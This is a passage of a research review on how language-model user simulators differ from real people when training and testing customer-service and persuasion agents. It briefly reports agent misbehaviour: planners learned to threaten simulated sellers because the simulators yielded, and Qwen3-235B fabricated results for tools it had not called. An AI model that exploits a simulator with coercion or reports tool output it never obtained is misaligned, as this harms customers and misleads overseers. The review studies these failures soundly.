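### Twenty people and a second set of personas

Zhang and colleagues hired 20 workers on Mechanical Turk to talk to TRIP, PPDPP and the model without a planner, and collected 50 conversations for each agent. TRIP did clearly better than the other two on both tasks, but the study is small. With 50 conversations per agent, two success rates have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the same 20 people produced all of the conversations. The workers tested only the complete version of TRIP, so the study doesn't show whether the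 population or the guessing helped with real people.

Zhang and colleagues also had annotators compare simulated users' replies with those of ten real people. Over whole conversations, the annotators found the simulated users more natural 34% of the time and the real people more natural 15% of the time, with the rest tied. The researchers took this as a sign that the simulators were reliable. But the annotators were probably rating polish, since they found the simulated users more natural than actual humans. Shi and colleagues' readers had also preferred some of the simulators that trained worse restaurant policies.

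The 300 test users were new to the planner, but they had the same 20 combinations and the same tactics as the training users, and the same model played them. TRIP's scores therefore show that it generalizes to new users created under the same scheme. *METRO* (2026) still uses this scheme, testing its negotiating agent on 200 simulated users from the same 20 categories.

*Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared the agents again, using personas designed for each task. A potential donor was well-off or short of money, compassionate or "rejective", rational or emotional, and easy or hard to convince. With these users, TRIP won donations 49.5% of the time and PPDPP 46.3%, so TRIP's lead shrank from 23 points to 3. Both did worse than a language model that reasoned about its strategy before each message (54.3%), which TRIP had beaten easily in the original study. TRIP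 still led PPDPP by 10 points in a different task, comforting people in distress. The new comparison also used a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to play both sides, so it is hard to say whether the personas or the model narrowed the gap.

They found little sign that TRIP tailored its persuasion to the user. Its mix of strategies varied less between personas (0.033 on their scale) than between conversations with the same persona (0.078). Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite with their own personas and a different measure. If He and colleagues' result holds more widely, training against the population produced a tougher general approach to persuasion rather than an agent that adapts to each person.

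Better guesses about the user can still help. He and colleagues trained one module to recognise which persona the agent was talking to and another to predict the user's reaction to each strategy. Together these raised donations from 50.0% to 59.8%, but added only 2 points in the comforting task. The first module also only had to choose from a short list of personas it had seen in training, which is easier than recognising real donors, who don't come from that list.

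### Do agreeable personas agree?

The participants in *Persuasion for Good* had filled in a personality questionnaire, so the personas can be compared with human data. More agreeable people were more likely to donate, as were people who described themselves as rational decision makers. The simulated users showed the opposite pattern, with PPDPP getting donations from 18% of the agreeable ones and 16% of the analytical ones, about half its average. The human participants were talking to human persuaders, but it is hard to see why that would reverse the pattern.

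Simulated users labeled agreeable have also been softer negotiators in other experiments. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agreeable buyers negotiating a refund gave up more than 40% of the money by the last turns, while highly neurotic ones mostly stayed below 10%. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 disputes between people over an online purchase with the same scenario acted out by pairs of language models given comparable personality profiles. Agreeableness lowered a negotiator's score in all three models tested, but no trait predicted the score among the people. The neurotic label matched human behavior better, since neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer in these disputes, and Zhang and colleagues' neurotic sellers made the fewest deals.

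A developer can't check a persona by giving it a personality test either. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models playing personas answered Big Five questionnaires about as consistently as people do, but their answers correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 with their later behavior.

Personality may also be the wrong way to divide up negotiators. The agents in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) did about equally well bargaining with real people who had tested as cooperative and with those who had tested as self-interested.

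The forty simulated users can still be useful for training even though their labels are wrong. The half-trained cooks in Overcooked were good practice partners despite not resembling human players much, and a planner can learn from any stubborn user. The wrong labels cause problems when a developer uses personality surveys to decide how many users of each type to include, or treats a good score with the "neurotic" personas as evidence that the agent will do well with neurotic people.

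The model that simulates the users may matter more than the personas. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, studied TRIP, PPDPP and two other planners, and found that all four relied heavily on a few strategies. When personas like Zhang and colleagues' were added, this reliance rose in all 36 comparisons, although the increases were not statistically significant. Replacing the model behind the simulated user had a much larger effect. In the price task, the planners' choices of strategy before and after the replacement had a similarity of only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when the agent's own model or the judge was changed.

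Huang and colleagues then added threats and aggressive demands to the list of bargaining moves. Over ten rounds of training, the planners they tracked chose these moves more and more often because the simulated sellers kept giving in. One seller, who had asked $550 for a sofa and loveseat, accepted $420 after the buyer warned that the furniture might never sell.

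## How far language-model users differ from real people

Learning to threaten simulated sellers is useless to a policy if real sellers would refuse. To measure how far simulated users differ from real ones, researchers have to give people and language models the same task and agent. Several groups did this in 2026, two of them with a customer-service test called τ-bench.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

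*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small online shop and a small airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 software tools for reading and changing these records, and a document with the shop's rules. One rule is that customers can exchange only orders that have arrived.

A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer by following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, Mei wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes Mei as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

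At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent mentioned $54.04 and $41.64. The agent gets 1 point if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until no ambiguity remained. This makes the scoring fast and objective, but the test leaves out undecided customers.

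Yao and colleagues also measure consistency, using the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of $k$ attempts. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a 75% chance of completing the task once, but only a 54% chance of completing it twice in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt, and about 25% in eight attempts out of eight. The customer has the same instruction every time, so a high score here shows that the agent can cope with different wordings of one request. It doesn't show that the agent can cope with different people.

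In τ-bench only the agent can use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds a telephone-company setting in which the simulated customer has tools too, because in technical support the agent often has to talk the customer through a repair. These tools and the customer's observations limit what it can do and report, so it is less likely to invent a result. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

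### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, an agent succeeded more often with most simulators than with people. The 451 participants, all living in the United States, played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 in both cases.

In one task, the agent asked for a name and a ZIP code. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

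The researchers compared users on four dimensions, each made up of several simple counts. These are some of the largest differences:

| Dimension | Count | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with words like "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information disclosure | Order numbers, emails and similar codes per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
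| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change the approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

UserLM-8b is a user simulator trained on real users' messages to chatbots. The last dimension is the least reliable, because the program counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all messages, not just those that follow an agent's error. But the transcripts do contain clear examples of reactions to errors. When an agent opened the wrong booking, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

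### The User-Sim Index

To combine these counts, the researchers give each one a similarity score. If $m$ is the simulator's average and $h$ the human average, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\,\min(m, h)}{m + h}$$

GPT-4o scores 7 for short messages, which make up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's. It scores 48 for polite messages, which make up 49.0% of its messages and 15.3% of people's. Averaging such scores within each dimension gives four scores. A fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The sixth, for outcomes, falls from 100 as the gap widens between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six.

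| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 89.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
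| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 46.9 |

The three simulators under "Other people" came closest to real people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate a customer better. HumanLM-opinion came last. Like UserLM-8b, it was trained to imitate users, and the researchers suspect that such models have trouble following τ-bench's detailed instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

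The index mostly compares averages, so it measures how realistic the average simulated user is but is a poor measure of how well the simulated users cover the range of real ones. Suppose exactly 29% of every simulated customer's messages were short and exactly 15.3% were polite. The simulator would score 100 on both counts even though none of its customers would be very terse or very polite.

The researchers also tried to close the gap with a better persona. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested only one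 such prompt, so a better one may exist, but correcting several habits at once appears to be hard.

τ-bench's score also often disagrees with participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. People can overlook a wrong database entry, so their judgment isn't always more accurate than the score. Still, training a policy on this score would do little to reward it for satisfying the customer.

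### Dialect, age and country

Everyone in that study lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the shop customers in τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The first experiment varied only the model playing the customer, on all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator therefore changed the same agent's measured success rate by up to 8.9 percentage points.

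Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks by difficulty to compare simulated customers with people. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they took three tasks that it never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to five times. Its average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages were close because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. With people, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed three times out of five. To prevent this cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues average the sizes of the gaps at each difficulty level, ignoring their direction. They call this average the calibration error, and it was 15.1 points.

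Some of that error comes from sorting the tasks by their success rate over five attempts. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a one in three chance of failing all five. The task would then count as 0% success, and the agent would do better on a second try even with the same simulator. This inflates the calibration error for every group, but it can't explain differences in success between groups, because all of them drew from the same 18 tasks.

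The table compares White speakers of Standard American English, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and participants aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries:

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
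| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The difference remained clear after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap widened to 19 points among people over 55, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because the two coincide in these groups.

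The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors are also less precise than they look, because most groups had only about 40 people with four tasks each. That gives roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level, so few that chance alone would produce an error of around 7 points.

In one notable kind of failure, the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English, and 32.2% with simulated customers, so the simulator matched neither group's rate.

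Conversations with simulated and real customers also fail for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40.0% with simulators. People misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. A policy that trains with simulators mostly practices avoiding its own mistakes and gets too little practice noticing the customer's mistakes.

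Seshadri and colleagues then tried to make the simulated customers more like particular groups by giving them a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They saw no obvious difference in how these simulated customers wrote. They also re-sorted the 18 tasks into difficulty levels for each new prompt, so part of these changes may be due to chance. Labelling simulated users as coming from a place is no evidence that the population covers people from there.

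### Language and expertise

All of Seshadri and colleagues' participants described themselves as at least proficient in English. Many people in India, Kenya and Nigeria speak it as a second language, so the country results offer some indirect evidence about second-language speakers. The agent's success rate was 3 to 6 points lower with participants from these countries than with young speakers of Standard American English, a difference that could be due to chance. The study doesn't cover customers who struggle to express a request in English or who write in another language.

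There is even less evidence about expertise. Seshadri and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI and adjusted their comparison between dialects for the answers, but they did not compare novices with experienced users. τ-bench is also poorly suited to measuring this difference, because the instructions give the customer nearly all the information they need. The technical support tasks in τ²-bench should be better suited, since a real novice can misread a setting or report a step they never took.

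Simulated novices probably know too much. The Google article *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) lists "sometimes encyclopedic knowledge" of a subject among the known faults of language-model users, along with unusual patience. A developer who adds "beginner" to a persona should therefore check whether the simulated user asks the questions a beginner would ask.

### A deliberately bad shop assistant

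A policy is often bad at the start of training, so its simulated users need to react to bad service as people do. The research paper *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two assistants for clothes shopping. The good one was helpful and had a working search. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. The 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant, and didn't know that there were two. After each shopping task, they reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn.

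The average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while the average satisfaction score was 0.23 with the bad one and 0.38 with the good one. Participants also accepted recommendations less often from the bad assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The role-played simulator received only an instruction. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and the third, a learned simulator, was fine-tuned on the participants' messages. In the main test, the two simulators that used human data were given only conversations with the good assistant, then talked to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as the participants had. The role-played simulator stayed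 largely polite and patient, so a policy trained with it would receive little penalty for annoying users.

A language model estimated the frustration in these simulated conversations. When Meshi and colleagues had the same model rate the real conversations, its ratings correlated only weakly with the frustration participants had reported (rank correlation 0.17). Human readers' ratings were no closer (0.12). The test therefore shows that the simulators wrote like annoyed customers, but not that they matched how such customers feel. This may be enough for training, since the policy receives only the messages.

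Classifiers could distinguish all three simulators from real people. One trained on real and simulated conversations was 99% accurate, and a much simpler one that used only words and word pairs was 92% accurate. The fine-tuned simulator had fewer obvious flaws, though. A classifier trained to detect the role-played simulator misclassified 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human.

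### Measuring which behavior is missing

A measure of coverage has to compare whole distributions instead of averages. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 simulators. Their real users came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, from which they took 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The method has four steps:

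1. A language model extracts the user's goal from each real conversation, and the simulator pursues the same goal with an assistant.
2. A language model describes how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background, responded to answers and wrote.
3. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
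4. An algorithm sorts all the descriptions into 500 clusters, each of which stands for one type of behavior.

Let $r_c$ be the share of real users in cluster $c$, $s_c$ the share of simulated users, and $m_c$ the average of the two. The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c r_c \ln\frac{r_c}{m_c} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_c s_c \ln\frac{s_c}{m_c}$$

The measure is 0 if real and simulated users have identical shares in every cluster, and 0.69 if they never fall in the same cluster. If a third of each group were in clusters containing none of the other, and the rest matched perfectly, it would be 0.23. If two thirds were, it would be 0.46.

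| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The gap between even the best simulators and real users was about as large as if a third of coding behavior and well over half of writing behavior had no counterpart in the other group. UserLM-8b's good result in writing is doubtful because its training data also came from WildChat. Some of the gap may also be due to the assistants, since the real users had talked to older versions of ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-122B, and people push back more when the answers are worse.

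Mehri and colleagues also measure the distance in each direction separately. One version, $\sum_c r_c \ln (r_c/s_c)$, is large when behavior that is common among real users is rare in simulation, which means poor coverage. The earlier bound on real failures also uses the ratio $r_c/s_c$, but its $C$ is the largest ratio, while this measure averages the logarithms of all of them. The other version swaps $r$ and $s$ and is large when the simulator often produces behavior that people rarely show. The two distances were nearly equal for most simulators, so these simulators missed real behavior and produced unrealistic behavior to a similar degree.

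The clusters show that, in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but missed those who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. In their place, it produced enthusiastic users who offered thanks, greetings and farewells.

Using several models adds limited variety because many of them behave alike. An equal mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the distance only from 0.246 to 0.226 in coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 in writing. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B produced a worse match than gemma-4-31B alone.

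The ranking of simulators depends heavily on the task. HumanLM-opinion came last on the User-Sim Index but nearly tied for first in Mehri and colleagues' coding evaluation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better in their evaluation than in τ-bench. Their simulators had only a short goal to pursue, while τ-bench's must follow a detailed script. The two evaluations also use different measures, so a developer can't choose a simulator from either ranking without testing it on the intended task.

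### From missing users to better training

These comparisons give good reason to think that most simulated populations lack terse, demanding customers who hold back their order numbers. A developer could use the results to add such customers. However, none of these studies trained a policy on the corrected population, so they don't show whether that policy would serve real customers better.

Some differences between simulated and real users probably don't matter for training. A customer who never says thank you needs the same refund as one who always does, so politeness may be as irrelevant as the colour of the table was for Tobin and colleagues' robot. But a customer who withholds the order number changes what the agent has to do. Both differences can increase Mehri and colleagues' distance, so a developer can't tell from the distance alone which one the policy needs to practise with.

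Meshi and Goldman consider it an open question how faithful a simulator must be to train a good agent. They propose to train shopping assistants with different simulators and measure how well each assistant does with real users. To test the effect of leaving out one type of user, such as terse customers, the same method would need two assistants that start out identical and get the same amount of training, one with terse customers and one without. Both would have to be tested with real customers of every kind, since training with terse customers leaves less time for training with others.

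## Customer-service agents and users written to be difficult

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that experiment in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, but with simulated customers instead of real ones in the final test. They listed four kinds of difficult behavior, built simulated users that showed each kind, and compared agents trained with and without those users.

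### Four kinds of difficult customer

They took the behaviors from marketing research on awkward customers and from logs of real chats with language models:

- Some customers ask for things the agent can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no option for seats. A language model adds three such requests to the original task.
- Some digress, for instance by asking where they should travel next, and complain if the agent ignores them.
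- Impatient customers may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- Others send incomplete messages. Some are very short ("Book train, 2"), and some break off in the middle, as if the customer had pressed Enter too early.

An agent can't book the right train if the simulated customer never mentions the travel date, so Shim and colleagues split each task into a list of pieces of information. A language model ticks off each piece when the customer mentions it, and anything lost from an unfinished message stays on the list. If the customer tries to leave before mentioning every piece, the program adds the remaining ones to the customer's last message. A second check keeps the customer from leaving before the agent has acted. The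 researchers reran any conversation in which a piece was still missing.

Shim and colleagues' simulated customers can be rude or vague, but they always reveal everything in the end. This makes the comparison fair but removes a common difficulty. Customers' own mistakes caused most of the failed conversations with people that Seshadri and colleagues read. A policy trained with Shim and colleagues' customers could learn to wait for a missing detail instead of asking for it.

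### How much success the agents lost

Five language models served as agents, on τ-bench and on travel bookings from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogue tasks. Averaged over the five, they lost these shares of the success rate they had with cooperative customers:

| Customer's behavior | Travel bookings | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent can't fulfil | 13% | 11% |
| Digressions | 31% | 28% |
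| Impatience | 8% | 13% |
| Incomplete messages | 24% | 11% |

GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.7% of the bookings with cooperative customers and at least 88% with each difficult type. GPT-4.1-nano's completion rate fell from 23.6% to 9.8% when customers digressed. Combined behaviors were harder even for GPT-4.1-mini, which completed 76.1% of the bookings when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages.

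When customers asked for something impossible, some agents kept rereading the same tool documentation, and Qwen3-235B made up results for tools it had not called. Impatient customers made every model apologise more. GPT-4.1-mini apologised in 14% of its booking messages, up from 1%, and each apology used one of the 30 steps it had per task.

The 30-step limit explains part of the loss. When it was raised to 50, the gap between cooperative and digressing customers shrank from 21 to 13 points for Qwen3-30B and from 14 to 10 for GPT-4.1-nano.

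Shim and colleagues also removed τ-bench's option of transferring the customer to a human. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini had used that option 17 times with cooperative customers and 87 times with impatient ones. Removing it tests whether the agent can finish the task itself, but a company might well want its agent to hand over an angry customer.

Some of these behaviors have since become easier for agents to handle. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested newer agents against the four types. On τ-bench's shop tasks, digressing customers, previously the hardest type, did not lower Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate, which was 62.0% with them and 58.8% with ordinary simulated customers. They still lowered Kimi K2.6's rate from 55.2% to 41.2%. On travel bookings, impossible requests cut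 Gemini's success rate from 94.0% to 65.2%, while the other three types had little effect.

Sharma and colleagues then had a program search for difficult customers. For each task, it rewrites the customer's instructions over 20 practice conversations and keeps the versions that make the agent fail. A version loses points if the customer withholds required information or behaves implausibly, which is meant to rule out the kind of sabotage seen in Overcooked. These customers lowered success on the shop tasks to 38.4% for Gemini and 27.2% for Kimi, lower than with any of the hand-written types. A fixed list evidently misses much of what is hard for a particular agent. The researchers used these customers only for testing, so it is not yet known whether practice with them helps.

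### Training with difficult customers

For the training experiment, Shim and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini handle travel bookings and kept 1,308 successful conversations for each training set. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. One version learned from cooperative customers only. Another learned from 40% cooperative customers and 15% of each difficult type. In the third, incomplete messages made up 30% and the other difficult types 10% each. These are the success rates in per cent:

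| Tested with | Cooperative only | Equal shares of difficult types | More incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customers | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| Requests the agent can't fulfil | 61.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Digressions | 83.1 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Impatience | 85.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

The mixed training did not reduce success with cooperative customers, even though it contained 60% fewer conversations with them. The small gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from impossible requests, where the agent had to learn to decline one part and still complete the rest. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised success with that type by 4 points but lowered it slightly with two others, so the average barely changed.

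The lack of a trade-off may not carry over to other settings. A booking takes the same steps whether or not the customer is polite, so practice with one type of customer also helps with the others. The agents also learned by copying successful conversations, which avoids a reinforcement learner's tendency to exploit its simulator.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the training generalizes, because the same program produced the customers for training and testing. Training on three types of customer and testing on the fourth would have shown whether an agent learns to cope with difficult people or only with the behaviors on the list. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) trains a customer-service chatbot on users who follow random combinations of written instructions, such as refusing to answer after repeated questions or becoming less satisfied when interrupted. It goes slightly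 further by using 127 combinations for training and another 127 for testing. This tests the chatbot on new combinations of familiar behaviors, but not on behaviors outside the written instructions.

### Directive Amplification

The main objection to written traits is that language models exaggerate them, which *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls Directive Amplification. When told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B described its own sobbing between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now."

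They measured the effect on τ-bench, whose original instructions contain many such directions. A language model removed the parts about mood and manner and left the facts of the task:

| Simulated customer | Measure | With directions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Frustrated wording | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length, characters | 1,218 | 514 |
| GPT-4o | Frustrated wording | 1.2% | 0.9% |
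| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |

The same written persona can therefore produce a very different customer when a developer changes the model that plays it. Labeling 10% of the personas in a population "impatient" sets how often that label comes up, but doesn't guarantee how those customers will behave.

Removing the directions raised the agent's average success on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% and made almost no difference on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the shop result to artificial difficulty. Overacting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the agent gained the most, 17 points, with GPT-4o, whose wording hardly changed, and only 2 points with GPT-5-mini, whose messages shrank by more than half. Removing the directions may also have changed how firmly customers insisted on their requests, which these counts don't measure.

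A written instruction can also be too weak. Shim and colleagues compared their simulator, which uses separate programs to produce the four behaviors, with one that only had them described in its prompt. When customers were meant to digress and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of the bookings with the prompt-only simulator and 76.1% with theirs.

### Controlling the strength of a trait

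*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by He, Kumar and colleagues, introduces TraitBasis, a method that sets the strength of a simulated customer's traits with numbers instead of words like "impatient", which have no fixed strength. The method uses a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. TraitBasis finds the direction in which these activations shift when the model writes like a customer with a certain trait, such as skepticism, confusion, impatience or incoherence. Adding a multiple of that shift to the activations while the model writes produces the trait, and larger multiples make it stronger. Adding the shifts for two traits combines them.

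They used these customers to extend τ-bench into a test called τ-Trait, on which leading models' performance fell by 2% to 30% on average. Testers can raise the strength of a trait gradually and see where an agent starts to fail. But they can't tell from this which setting matches a real impatient customer, and the same setting may have different effects in two models because every model has its own activations.

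Zhu and colleagues base the strength of simulated users' traits on real people. From conversations in WildChat they built 7,275 profiles, each with up to 15 instructions about how one person writes. Most instructions include quotations from that person's messages, which show, for example, how many filler words to use. A language model compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects, including tone, writing style and pacing. It found a match in 45.3% of comparisons when the simulator had a profile, and in 24.2% when it had only the goal. For writing style, the match rate rose from 6% to 26%, so GPT-4o usually failed to write like the person even with a detailed profile.

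On τ-bench, customers with randomly chosen profiles lowered the agent's success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks, compared with customers who had no persona. These averages are uncertain because results for the same simulator typically varied by 6 to 8 points depending on the profiles drawn. WildChat users are also mostly young people chatting with an assistant, not customers with a complaint.

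In one failure that shows what such profiles add, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without saying which ones, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Shim and colleagues' tracker would eventually have made the customer name the reservations. Training on ambiguous requests like this could teach an agent to ask before it does something it can't undo.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to show 13 difficult behaviors found in user data, such as gradually changing what counts as a good answer. The simulator is rewarded for showing the behavior naturally and at a suitable point in the conversation, so a simulated customer who complains in every message should score badly.

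### What a policy learns from a caricature

Training with exaggerated customers can still be good practice if the right response to them is also right for real customers. An agent that learns to confirm the details after "Book train, 2" will do the same for a real customer who writes that way. But the agent may also come to rely on cues that only exaggerated customers give. If every upset customer in training acts out their sobs, the agent can learn to look for sobbing and miss the anger in a short, plain message.

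*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence from people. It trained an assistant to ask useful questions, using a simple hand-made model of impatience. Part of what the assistant learned carried over to real participants, but they answered fewer of its questions than the researchers had expected from the simulation. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, so their patience depends on what information is still missing. A policy can't learn this from a simulated user whose patience follows a fixed rule.

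Even a simulated user that argues a realistic amount may argue in different situations than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real replies from WildChat with simulated ones written at the same point in the conversation. After the assistant had challenged something the user said, one GPT-based simulator disputed the challenge 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users disputed it 19% and 24% of the time, respectively.

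If an assistant's challenges are right half the time, an objection from that simulator means a 70% chance that the assistant was wrong (49 out of 49 + 21), compared with 56% for an objection from a real person (24 out of 24 + 19). A policy trained with the simulator would learn to give in to objections more readily than it should. Huang found that three other simulators, one based on GPT and two on Claude, reacted to being challenged or supported much more like real users, so these reactions have to be measured for each simulator.

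Giving in is costly when the customer wants something against the rules. In a test conversation from *EIBench* (2026), a customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, well past the 14-day limit, and threatens to leave bad reviews. Before reinforcement learning, the model keeps repeating the rule and the customer gets angrier. After training, it acknowledges the customer's feelings, asks what is wrong and offers a solution within the rules, which the customer accepts. This is only one conversation, and a real customer might be harder to satisfy, but it shows that a model can learn to calm a simulated customer without giving in.

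### Customers who lie

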